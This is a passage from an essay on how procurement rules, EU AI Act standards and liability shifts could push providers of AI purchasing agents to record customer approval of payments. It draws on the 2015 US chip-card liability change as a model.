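People who can't get a rule into a specification can try to make vendors lose money by leaving it out. A government can do this as a customer, as the accessibility guidelines show. If federal agencies bought only agents that recorded who approved each payment above $1,000, vendors would have to build the feature, and some would probably sell the same version to everyone. Others might sell a government edition and leave the feature out of the consumer product, whose buyers have less bargaining power.

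The European Commission can ask the European standards bodies to write standards that support a law, and a company that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the legal duties it covers. If the bodies fail to deliver an adequate standard under the AI Act, the Commission can issue common specifications instead. This gives elected institutions some control over the result, but the process is slow. The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI partly because the standards were late.

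Liability can work without anyone specifying a technical design. The technical standard for chip cards had existed since the 1990s, and the cards had been common in Europe for years before most American shops accepted them. In October 2015 the card networks changed their US rules so that a shop without a chip terminal would usually bear the loss from a counterfeit chip card. According to Visa, the number of US merchant locations accepting its chip cards rose from about 392,000 that September to more than 3 million by the end of 2018. The standard spread when the losses from not using it shifted to the shops, which could install the terminals.

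A similar rule for agents could make the agent's provider pay for any disputed purchase unless it could produce good evidence that the customer had approved it. Providers would then have a reason to care about approval under any protocol. The card networks could write this rule themselves, as they did for chips in 2015, when they wanted to reduce fraud that was costing their member banks money. But they have less reason to discourage purchases that customers merely regret, since they earn fees on those too.
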